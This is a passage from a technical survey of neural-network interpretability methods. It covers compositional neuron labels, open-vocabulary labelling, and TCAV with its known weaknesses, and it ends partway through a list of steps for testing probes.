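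La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, compared single concepts with three-concept formulas. The mean IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.08, which they attributed to the length of the formulas. The share of the highlighted area that fell inside the labelled region rose only from 14% to 15%. They also hid everything in each image except the labelled region and measured how similar the unit's activations were to the original ones. The similarity was 0.62 for single concepts and 0.57 for formulas, so the formulas did no better at isolating what the units respond to.

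A formula can have a high IoU without explaining what a unit does. Mu and Andreas also studied a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and counted a unit as active whenever its output was above zero. The formula for unit 473 requires, in essence, that the first sentence contains a noun and the second does not contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". Its IoU is 0.586, compared with 0.123 for a unit that clearly reacts to the word "man", yet Mu and Andreas call unit 473's role unclear. Nearly every sentence contains a noun, so the formula mainly reflects that the unit is active most of the time.

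### Provably optimal formulas

Beam search can miss the best formula because it discards concepts that look weak at first but would help in a longer combination. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, measured how often this happens. Their algorithm finds the best formula of the permitted length under the usual rules for combining concepts. For each partial formula, it calculates bounds on the IoU that extensions of the formula could reach. It drops a partial formula once the upper bound falls below a score that another candidate is certain to achieve, and it stops when no candidates remain.

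With Broden, beam search returned a different formula for 9% of units in a ResNet-18, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet-161. Where the two methods disagreed, the mean IoU rose only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet, from 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet. So beam search's shortcuts are not a major reason why units remain unlabelled.

In some cases, beam search and the optimal algorithm returned formulas with the same IoU but different meanings. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The image set contains no ball pits in dining rooms, so nothing supports that claim. The optimal algorithm returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which does not imply it.

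The algorithm takes about as long as ordinary beam search, roughly 96 minutes per unit with Broden. But it can be much slower for units whose IoU stays below 0.04, because thousands of formulas fit them about equally badly. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest using beam search for those units, since the best of many poor labels is of little interest.

### Weaker activations

These formulas describe only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. To cover the rest, La Rosa and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to divide each ResNet-18 unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, then searched for a three-concept formula for each range.

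This recovers information that the usual threshold hides. Unit 455, for example, responds to streets in all ranges, but the settings become more specific as the activation rises. Unit 368 has unrelated labels in different ranges, including windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand and judged about 85% to be polysemantic over the full range, though they warn that these judgements are subjective. Mu and Andreas found 31% when they looked only at the highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues' criterion also counts a unit as polysemantic more readily, because one unrelated label in any of five ranges is enough.

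The lowest range had the highest mean IoU (0.27, against 0.09 for the highest range), but 93% of its labels were unspecific, typically unions of colours such as "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues ran the same search on untrained networks with random weights and got unspecific labels in every range. They conclude that the search defaults to such labels when activations follow no concept. A high IoU in a low range can therefore arise simply because the activations and the label both cover a large part of every image.

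### Open vocabularies

Newer methods replace the labelled image set with models that connect pictures and text. Hernandez and colleagues introduced MILAN in 2022, a captioning model trained on human descriptions of about 20,000 units. It generates a phrase for each unit from the 15 images that activate it most. CLIP-Dissect, by Oikarinen and Weng, uses CLIP, which scores how well a text fits an image. It gives each unit the word that best fits its most activating images, with a penalty for words that fit most images. The words still come from a list, usually the 20,000 most common in English, but nobody has to outline concepts in the images.

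Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, label units without a predefined concept list. Their method, Describe-and-Dissect, captions a unit's top images, has a language model summarise the captions into five candidate labels, and generates ten new pictures for each candidate. It then chooses a label mainly by how strongly these pictures activate the unit. Raters saw the top ten images of each unit in a ResNet-50 and picked the best of four labels. They chose the label from Describe-and-Dissect 51% of the time, CLIP-Dissect 23%, and MILAN and network dissection 13% each. Free phrases evidently describe top images better than single words do. As with the earlier ratings, though, the raters did not see what else activates the unit or what fails to activate it.

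Like a longer formula, a larger vocabulary raises scores because the method picks the best of more candidates. The method also always picks a label, even if none fits well. In *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025) applied CLIP-Dissect with 30,427 words to a network trained on video from a camera worn by a small child. They checked how many of 200 object classes appeared among the labels of its units. Just under 50% did, compared with about 28% for a copy of the network with random weights. Some of the random copy's labels may not be arbitrary, since random filters do respond to some colours and shapes, but they can't be evidence that the network learned the objects they name. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that some labels are spurious, and then test whether labelled units can be used to pick out the right object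 from four pictures.

Comparing labels with human descriptions is not a reliable check either. Bai and colleagues measured how similar labels were to the human descriptions in MILAN's collection, and found that labelling every unit "depictions" scored better than any real method. They suspect that the human descriptions differ so much that a vague word comes closest to all of them.

### Testing labels with generated images

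*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests a unit's label by generating images from it with a text-to-image model and running them through the network along with ordinary control photographs. One of its two scores, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen control image. A label unrelated to the unit should get about 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

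Kopf and colleagues first tried this on output units, whose correct labels are the class names. The correct names had AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, and random names 0.44 to 0.49. They then tested labels for 50 units near the end of each of six networks. MILAN's labels averaged between 0.44 and 0.65, hardly better than chance, and CLIP-Dissect's averaged between 0.78 and 0.95. INVERT's ranged from 0.73 to 0.96, but it has an advantage because it uses AUC to choose labelled concepts that a unit separates well from other images. In a ResNet-18, all methods tended to do worse in earlier layers.

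Some of MILAN's low scores may be due to the image generator, since labels such as "white areas" or "similar patterns" are hard to draw. A high score can show that the named thing activates the unit, but not that the name covers everything that activates it. Pictures of bullrings would probably activate unit 106 more than most photographs do, so "bullring" could get a high AUC although the unit responds to many other sports grounds. A label that names only one of a polysemantic unit's several subjects could also score high.

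### Unlabelled units and alien concepts

A unit that tracked a concept with no human equivalent would probably go unlabelled, but the reverse inference, from an unlabelled unit to such a concept, is much weaker. Rotating AlexNet's conv5 representation removed most of the layer's detectors but no information, so it cannot have replaced familiar concepts with ones that have no human equivalent. It only mixed the familiar concepts across units, so fewer individual units matched a concept in the list.

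Unlabelled units in an ordinary network may be mixtures of the same kind. A unit that responds to windmills and closets mixes two concepts with plain English names, and methods such as sparse autoencoders try to separate them into different directions. The vertical-rails unit also has a plain English name, but the compilers of Broden had no reason to include it. Other unlabelled units may do little. Bau and colleagues found that units important to many scene classes match concepts better than units important to one class or none.

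To argue convincingly that a network has an alien concept, researchers would need to find a unit or direction that the network relies on and that responds consistently to new images, but that no phrase or combination of phrases describes. Even then, people might learn to predict its responses from examples. They would then be able to grasp the concept but not yet have a name for it. Hewitt and colleagues hope for concepts like this when they propose coining new words.

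## TCAV: testing a classifier with concepts defined by example images

TCAV measures whether a concept, such as "striped", pushes a network towards predicting a class, such as "zebra". It gives one number for each combination of concept, class and layer.

### From a folder of pictures to a score

The procedure of Kim and colleagues has six steps.

1. Collect pictures that show the concept and a second set of random pictures.
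2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of one layer, flattened into one list per picture.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. Its boundary is flat, like a sheet of paper through the activation space. The concept activation vector (CAV) *v* is the direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing to the concept's side and scaled to length 1.
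4. Take pictures of the class, here zebras. For each picture *x*, compute the gradient of the zebra output *h*, which lists how fast that output rises as each activation rises.
5. Multiply the gradient by the CAV, entry by entry, and add up the products: *S*(*x*) = ∇*h* · *v*. This is the directional derivative, or sensitivity. It is the rate at which the zebra output changes when the activations move a tiny step in the "striped" direction.
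6. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which *S*(*x*) is positive.

Suppose that a layer has only two activations, the CAV is (0.8, 0.6) and there are four zebra pictures.

| Picture | Gradient | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 | Yes |
| 2 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.08 − 0.06 = 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | (2, 1) | 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 | Yes |
| 4 | (−0.5, 0.2) | −0.4 + 0.12 = −0.28 | No |

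The score is 3/4 = 0.75. Picture 2 counts as much as picture 3, although its sensitivity is 110 times smaller. If another set of random pictures had turned the CAV slightly, to (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity of picture 2 would be −0.02. The other three sensitivities would keep their signs, and the score would drop to 0.5.

A high score therefore means that the concept's influence is widespread in the class, though it may be weak in every image. The score also doesn't depend directly on how striped the zebras are, because the calculation uses the zebra pictures only to compute gradients.

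In *E-TCAV*, Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove that if everything after the chosen layer is linear, apart from added constants, the gradient is the same for every picture. All the sensitivities for one CAV are then equal, so its score must be 0 or 1. Many common networks meet this condition at their last convolutional layer, which is followed only by averaging and one linear layer. An average score of 0.7 over many CAVs at such a layer means that the sensitivity was positive for 70% of the CAVs, not for 70% of the zebra pictures.

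### Repeated runs and relative CAVs

Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, even if both are random. To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues compute each CAV many times, typically 500, with a different random set each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect if the concept has no consistent effect. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the t-test.

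In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) use a stricter comparison. They also compute scores for CAVs trained on two random sets, and test whether the concept's average score differs from the average for these random CAVs. The random CAVs' average is often close to 0.5, but it need not be.

A concept can pass either test even if its effect is small. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 500 runs has a standard error of about 0.0045, so even an average of 0.52 would pass easily. The runs also use the same concept pictures, so the test cannot detect bias in them.

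A relative CAV replaces the random set with examples of a related concept. Training on brown hair against black hair gives a direction that separates the two and ignores what they have in common. For zebras, Kim and colleagues trained a relative CAV on striped textures against dotted and meshed ones. With only two concepts, swapping them reverses the CAV, so their scores add up to 1 (unless some sensitivities are exactly zero). One score will normally exceed 0.5 even if the network relies on neither concept, and the significance test is the only protection against mistaking that score for evidence of reliance.

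### The original experiments

Kim and colleagues first checked whether CAVs matched their names by sorting pictures by how similar they were to each CAV. A CAV for "CEO" ranked pinstripes highest among pictures of stripes, and one for "model women" ranked women in neckties highest among pictures of neckties. The rankings make sense, but they also show that a CAV reflects whatever its example pictures share, such as the clothes that CEOs wear.

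TCAV tests of two widely used classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3, gave some expected results: red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Other results pointed to biases in the training data. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and a racial concept was relevant to "ping-pong ball", which confirmed an earlier observation by other researchers. For "dumbbell", 30 pictures per concept from an image search were enough to show that "arms" mattered more than the other concepts tested. An earlier visualisation had suggested the same by producing a dumbbell with an arm attached.

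Kim and colleagues also built a test case with an independent answer to compare with, since none of these results has one. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption in each. They then trained four networks, each on a version of this set with a different share of the captions replaced by random words. Each network could learn from the picture, the caption or both. To find out which it used, they removed the captions and measured accuracy again.

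For cabs, all four networks remained accurate without captions, and the TCAV score for the image concept was high. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the score for the image concept rose as the training captions became less reliable. This is the best evidence in the paper that the score tracks what a network uses, but it covers only four networks and two cues that are easy to tell apart.

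A test of saliency maps used the same networks and 50 people recruited online. They saw pictures with maps of the important pixels and rated how much the picture and the caption mattered to the model. The maps conveyed the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and people were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The saliency maps misled people here, but nobody saw TCAV scores, so the experiment didn't test whether those scores would have helped.

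The last application was to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For level 4, the TCAV scores were high for the signs that doctors look for and low for an irrelevant one. For level 1, the score was also fairly high for a type of aneurysm that usually indicates a higher level. Consistent with this, the model often graded level 1 cases as level 2. The doctor who advised on the study said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight at level 1. TCAV was designed for this kind of use, in which an expert knows which concepts to test and can recognise a wrong answer.

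### How much the random pictures matter

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) point out in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the same TCAV test may give a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. They prove that the variance of a CAV decreases as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples. Experiments with images, text, tables and combined image-text models were consistent with this.

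However, the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to borderline inputs like picture 2 in the example, whose sensitivity is so close to zero that a tiny change in the CAV flips its sign. If the true sensitivity is *μ* and the noise from one random example has standard deviation *σ*, the sensitivity measured with *N* random examples is positive with probability Φ(√*N* *μ*/*σ*), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For *μ*/*σ* = 0.02, that is 58% with 100 examples and 98% with 10,000. The measured sign stays random for an input whose true sensitivity is exactly zero, and an input with a very small sensitivity may need more examples than are available.

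The choice of linear classifier also affects how much the score varies, so borderline inputs are probably not the whole explanation. In one layer of a text classifier based on the language model BERT, the curve that Wenkmann and Garreau fitted to the score's variance levels off at 0.023 (a standard deviation of 0.15) with logistic regression, and at almost zero with a simpler method called difference of means. In this method, the CAV is the average activations of the concept examples minus those of the random examples.

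Aslam and colleagues also attribute the variation in scores to the classifier that separates concept examples from random ones. The original method uses a support vector machine, whose boundary depends on the few examples nearest to it, so a new random set can shift the boundary considerably. Difference of means uses averages, which vary less. In a ResNet-50 that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, switching to this method cut the average standard deviation of the scores from 0.27 to 0.11. The switch had no effect on a set of artificial shapes.

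A steadier CAV may still be worse. When Aslam and colleagues compared scores between layers of the same ResNet-50 design trained on ImageNet, the scores mostly agreed less when the CAVs came from difference of means than when they came from the support vector machine. They suspect that difference of means finds a worse direction when the task is complex.

### Averaging runs or softening the vote

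To get stable scores from a fixed number of random examples, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the examples into several sets, training one CAV on each set and averaging the scores. The variance of the average falls as 1/*s* with *s* independent runs.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) object in *α-TCAV* that dividing the examples into several sets makes each CAV noisier and pulls the average score towards 0.5. For an input with *μ*/*σ* = 0.1, a CAV trained on a single set of 400 examples gives a positive sensitivity 98% of the time, but a CAV trained on one of four sets of 100 does so only 84% of the time.

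α-TCAV addresses this by training one CAV on all the examples and softening the vote. It counts each input as Φ(*α* *S*(*x*)) instead of 0 or 1, where *α* sets how sharply the vote changes around zero. A sensitivity near zero contributes about 1/2, while a large negative or positive one contributes almost 0 or 1, respectively. One natural choice is *α* = 1/*τ*, where *τ* is the standard deviation of that input's sensitivity over different random draws. Under the paper's assumptions, the vote is then the probability that the true sensitivity is positive.

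Suppose *τ* is 0.2 for all four zebra pictures. The votes are about 1, 0.54, 1 and 0.08, and the score is 0.66. Turning the CAV to (0.6, 0.8) raises this score to 0.68, while the same turn lowers the original score from 0.75 to 0.5.

In Schnoor and colleagues' mathematical model, a second, gentler choice of *α* reproduces the average of the multi-run method with roughly a third less variance. They tested both choices on bird photographs with ten attributes and ten species, redrawing the examples 250 times per setting. The softer scores varied less, as predicted, but the ranking of the concepts barely changed. So α-TCAV mainly helps people who read the score as a quantity or who care about a concept near the neutral point, and it helps little if they only want to know which of several clearly different concepts matters most.

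The bird experiment also shows that smoothing, whether by more random draws or a softer vote, cannot correct bias in the examples. Some attributes are more common in some species, so a CAV trained on all birds with an attribute against all birds without it partly separates the species. Schnoor and colleagues built a second direction from comparisons within each species, and the share of pictures with a positive sensitivity was sometimes very different from the share for the first direction.

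### Different pictures of the same concept

Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how much a CAV depends on the source of its example images. For each of 32 concepts, they trained one CAV with the ADE images and another with the Pascal images, both in the same scene classifier, and calculated the cosine between the two directions. A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

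The average cosine between the two CAVs for a concept was only about 0.08. It was 0.27 for "ceiling" and −0.02 for "rock". Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about ±0.04, so many of these pairs were hardly more alike than random directions.

Yet both sets of CAVs recognised their concepts well, ranking a picture with the concept above one without it 92% of the time for ADE and 88% for Pascal. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, many directions can separate the same two sets of pictures. But a TCAV score depends on which direction is used, because the method multiplies it by the gradient. Good accuracy on test pictures therefore does not guarantee a reliable score.

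Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections are the cause. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE images. They found similar discrepancies when they explained each scene class as a weighted sum of labelled concepts. With ADE, the leading concepts for an ice hockey arena were "grandstand", "goal", "ice-rink" and "scoreboard". With Pascal, they were "plaything" and "road". The second list looks absurd, probably because Pascal's labels included no better concepts.

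A CAV also depends on the example images that lack the concept. Nicolson and colleagues tested a melanoma classifier with medical concepts such as irregular streaks and irregular blood vessels. With random skin images as the contrast, the linear classifiers were only 50–65% accurate, barely better than guessing. With images in which a doctor had marked the feature as absent, accuracy rose to 60–75%. However, CAVs with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, then often resembled each other more than any other concept's CAV. Each pair shared its "absent" images, so both CAVs may mainly reflect what distinguishes those images from the rest.

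This case is worrying because the scores looked good. For many concepts they were consistent across layers, and irregular features scored high for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect. The two kinds of CAV even gave similar scores. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that neither set can be interpreted, so plausible scores are weak evidence that a CAV represents the concept it is labeled with.

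### Concepts that occur together

If two concepts usually appear together, their CAVs can become entangled, so that each partly represents the other. Nicolson and colleagues studied this with Elements, a dataset of artificial images of coloured and textured shapes. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were more similar in a version where only triangles could be red than in one where colour and shape were independent. In a third version, where every triangle was red and nothing else was, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

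Nicolson and colleagues then computed scores for the class "striped triangles", whose definition does not include colour. In the first version, only "striped" and "triangle" scored high across several layers. In the second, "red" also did. They call the score for "red" misleading because the network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles and therefore probably did not use red.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because a network can treat red as evidence for a triangle without making mistakes if only triangles are red and it recognises the other triangles by shape. Testing the network on striped red squares would show whether it does this, since a network that relies on red should mistake some of them for triangles. The TCAV score cannot distinguish a network that uses red from one whose "red" direction overlaps with "triangle".

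*ICON decomposition* (2026) describes the general problem that a concept's score includes the contributions of correlated concepts. In the finding about aprons, for example, the pictures of women may differ from the contrast pictures in clothing or setting, and the score for "female" would include the effect of those differences.

A CAV can also encode the absence of other concepts. In Elements, where each shape has only one colour, the CAV for "red" pointed partly away from those for "blue" and "green", so it represented "red, and neither blue nor green". Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing the CAVs of related concepts before interpreting any score, though this reveals overlaps only with concepts the analyst thought to include.

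### Layers and positions

A concept's measured influence on a class can change with the layer. In the Elements dataset, Nicolson and colleagues found that "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next, or the reverse, even though linear classifiers recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy in both layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, "striped" raised the outputs for "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer but had no clear effect in earlier ones.

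To measure how often layers disagree, they computed a consistency score for each pair of concept and class. The score is 1 if all layers agree on whether the concept's influence on the class is positive or negative, and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for ImageNet, but 23% of the pairs in Elements and 14% in ImageNet scored 0.5 or less, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the majority.

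Some disagreement between layers' scores is unavoidable. Nicolson and colleagues prove that a fixed step in one layer can match a fixed step in a later layer for all inputs only if the computation between them has a very special form, such as a purely linear one. For example, suppose a step adds 2 to a unit's value before a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A value of 1 becomes 3, and the output rises by 2, but a value of −3 becomes −1, and the output stays at zero. Because the same step has different effects on different inputs, scores from two layers measure slightly different things. Testing several layers reveals a conflict but does not show which layer's score to trust.

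A CAV for a convolutional layer can also depend on where the concept appears in the example images, because it has separate weights for every position. Nicolson and colleagues mapped the size of these weights. When all the striped objects in the examples were on the left, the weights were large on the left and close to zero on the right, so the resulting score barely depended on the right half of the image.

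This can be useful if the analyst does it on purpose. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left had high scores, while CAVs for the right often scored no differently from random ones. The network had learned that position mattered. In the melanoma classifier, the map showed that the CAV for dark image borders depended on position by accident. Most of its weight was at the top, and training it on randomly flipped pictures made it more accurate.

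### Concepts that are harder than the classes they explain

Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" suggests that the network recognises the bed first and infers the bedroom from it. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt this, because many concepts are harder to recognise than the classes they are supposed to explain. They trained linear classifiers to detect Broden's concepts from the features of an ImageNet network and measured average precision, adjusted for how common each concept or class is. Average precision is higher when a classifier ranks pictures with the concept above the others.

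The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the 365 scene classes. It was 2.3% for bird attributes and 65.9% for bird species. The class "bathroom" reached 43.3%, but an explanation method related to TCAV explained it with "toilet" (39.9%), "shower" (18.8%), "countertop" (12.6%), "bathtub" (11.1%) and "screen door" (9.6%).

The comparison is somewhat biased against the concepts. The class figures come from networks trained on those classes, while each concept was predicted only by a linear classifier on features learned for another task, often with few labelled examples. A network could also combine a faint, unreliable sign of a shower with many other clues. Still, if an analyst cannot reliably find a concept in a layer, there is little reason to name a CAV after it. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, which they describe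 as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

### How many concepts people can follow

The third problem Ramaswamy and colleagues examined concerns the people who use the explanations. They divided 125 people into four groups. Three groups saw photographs and marked 8, 16 or 32 concepts, depending on the group, as present or absent. They also saw explanations of four scene classes as weighted sums of those concepts. The fourth group saw ten example pictures per class instead.

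| Explanation | Concepts in the picture that people recognised | Model's class identified | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example pictures | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

For the concept lists, the third column shows how often the weighted sum of the ticked concepts pointed to the class the model had chosen. Guessing among four classes would give 25%. The concepts did barely better than plain example pictures, which took less time.

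When participants could choose explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, knowing that longer ones matched the model more often, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should contain no more than 32 concepts. This limit is based on what participants preferred, and their ability to recognize concepts was already declining between 8 and 16. Most participants also knew little about machine learning, and an engineer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

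A typical TCAV study tests only a handful of concepts per class, well within this limit, but the analyst has to pick them. With a dictionary as large as Broden, the analyst must choose either which concepts to test or which of the resulting scores to show.

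## Concepts that can be detected in a network but are not used by it

To test whether a network uses a concept that a unit or probe can detect, researchers either alter the activations and see how the output changes, or alter the concept in the input and compare the change in output with what an explanation method predicted.

### Removing units from VGG-16

After matching 93 concepts to units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer, Bau and colleagues switched off the layer's 512 units one at a time and, for each of the 365 scene classes, ranked them by how much accuracy on that class fell. The top four units for "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. They then switched off groups of units and measured how well the network still distinguished ski resorts from other scenes, and how often it picked the right class out of 365.

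| Units removed | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| (Guessing) | 50% | 0.27% |

Half of the images in the ski-resort test show ski resorts, so a network that never predicts "ski resort" scores 50%. If false alarms are rare, an accuracy of 81.4% means that the network recognises about 63% of ski resorts, 64.0% means about 28%, and 53.5% means about 7%.

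The other classes follow the same pattern. Removing the 20 units most important to a class lowers accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowers it by only 3.6 points. For ski resorts, Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured accuracy on separate test images, so the losses don't come from picking units that happened to suit the test images.

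Units that matter to many classes tend to have a higher IoU with their best-matching concept. This may be because a snow detector, for example, helps with many winter scenes, while a unit that matters to only one class responds to a mixture of cues that has no name.

This is good evidence that the network uses these units, but weaker evidence that their labels are correct. The label "snow" describes only the top 1% of a unit's activations, while ablation removes all of its activations. A closer test would compare how much ablation harms the classification of ski resort images with and without visible snow. If the unit matters because it detects snow, removing it should do little harm on the images without snow.

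### Selective units and overall accuracy

Two years earlier, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, had cast doubt on the importance of units that respond to one kind of thing. They measured each unit's class selectivity:

selectivity = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and *b* is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5, and a unit that responds only to dogs has a selectivity of 1.

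Morcos and colleagues removed units from networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet, and found that selective units were no more important to accuracy than unselective ones. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was −0.428, so selective units tended to matter less. Most of this effect came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. The researchers concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to importance and might even harm performance.

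Zhou, Sun and colleagues, some of whom had worked on network dissection, replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They confirmed the result but argued that overall accuracy hides what a unit does. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, they removed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Each class makes up 1/365 of the test, so losing 23 points on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

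Removing a waterfall unit halved the network's accuracy on waterfalls, and for more than half of the conv5 units, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10%. The worst of 365 results would look bad even by chance, but the largest gains after removing a unit were slight, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Removing the five most informative units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing random units had almost no effect.

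Selectivity predicted the damage to the worst-hit class well, although higher selectivity went with less damage overall. IoU with a Broden concept also predicted the damage to that class, but less well. Zhou and colleagues explain that units aligned with a concept spread their contribution over many classes.

In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out that several units may do the same job, so removing one can make it look unimportant. Removal also cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective units. They therefore trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* (2020) summarizes the finding that networks do not need to learn selective units and that learning them sometimes impairs performance. Timing may matter too, since *On the Special Role of Class-Selective Neurons in Early Training* (2023) reports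 that selectivity is important for learning in the early epochs (passes through the training data).

These results are compatible. A network trained with a penalty can find another solution, but an ordinary network may still rely on the selective units it has. Zhou and colleagues have the better evidence on whether it does, because they tested the classes for which each unit should matter.

### A good detector with a misleading TCAV score

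The direction that best detects a concept can also differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. For example, a layer might have two units, where unit 1 outputs the concept plus some noise, unit 2 outputs only the same noise, and the network's output copies unit 2.

| Input | Concept | Noise | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 − unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
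| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

No threshold on unit 1 alone sorts all four inputs correctly, because unit 1 also contains noise. Subtracting unit 2 cancels the noise and leaves only the concept, so a linear probe learns "unit 1 minus unit 2". Scaled to length 1, this CAV is (0.71, −0.71).

The output depends only on unit 2, so its gradient is (0, 1) for every input. The sensitivity is therefore always 0 × 0.71 + 1 × (−0.71) = −0.71, and the TCAV score, which is the share of inputs with a positive sensitivity, is 0. An analyst would conclude that the concept strongly lowers the output.

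The concept has no effect on the output. Adding it to input A gives input C, and the output stays at 0. Adding it to B gives D, and the output stays at 2. Repeating the test with new examples doesn't expose the mistake, because the probe finds the same direction each time and a steady score of 0 easily passes the significance test. The negative sensitivity comes entirely from the probe's weight on unit 2, which cancels noise.

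In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) call this directional divergence and trace the explanation to brain-imaging research. They recommend using the difference of means, which they call a pattern-CAV, instead of a probe's weights. In the example, the average activations are (2, 1) with the concept and (1, 1) without it. The difference is (1, 0), exactly the direction the concept moves the activations, and the sensitivity along it is 0. With real examples, the noise never balances perfectly, so the sign of the sensitivity varies between runs and the average score is close to 0.5.

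To test this on real networks, Pahde and colleagues needed concepts whose true directions they could measure. They printed timestamps on some photographs of melanomas, brightened some x-rays of children's hands, and generated cartoon birds with interchangeable parts, so they could compare the activations for the same picture with and without the concept. The CAV from a support vector machine was better at detecting the concept, but the difference of means was closer to the true direction in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and for all three sets of images.

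The birds also provide a test of TCAV. Each of the ten classes has one defining part, such as a type of wing or beak, and the other parts are random, so an accurate network has to use the defining part. Pahde and colleagues measured how far the TCAV score for that part was from the neutral 0.5. In VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, CAVs computed as a difference of means gave the maximum distance of 0.5, while CAVs from probes gave smaller distances. In ResNet-18, every method reached the maximum. But this measure ignores whether the score is above or below 0.5, so the false result in the two-unit example would also get the maximum. Maps of the sensitivity at each position are more informative. For wings in VGG-16, they showed that noise in the probe's CAV outweighed the positive sensitivity at the wing and made the total negative.

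Pahde and colleagues also used CAVs to retrain networks to ignore the timestamps. In VGG-16, retraining with difference-of-means CAVs reduced the timestamp's share of the evidence for a prediction from 62% to 26%, while CAVs from various probes reduced it only to between 54% and 60%. In ResNet-18, the share started at 30%, and no method lowered it by more than two points. Pahde and colleagues still recommend probes for applications that only need to detect a concept.

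The difference of means cancels only noise that is unrelated to the concept. If input B is missing from the examples, the average without the concept becomes (0, 0), the difference becomes (2, 1), and the sensitivity is positive, although the output still doesn't depend on the concept.

### Probes trained without the concept

Such correlations are common in photographs, since horses often stand on grass and cars on roads. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how well a probe can detect a concept, such as "horse", from correlated features alone.

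1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on more pictures without horses and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as horses.
3. Train a second probe to tell these false alarms from other pictures without horses.
4. Test both probes on new pictures, half of which show horses.

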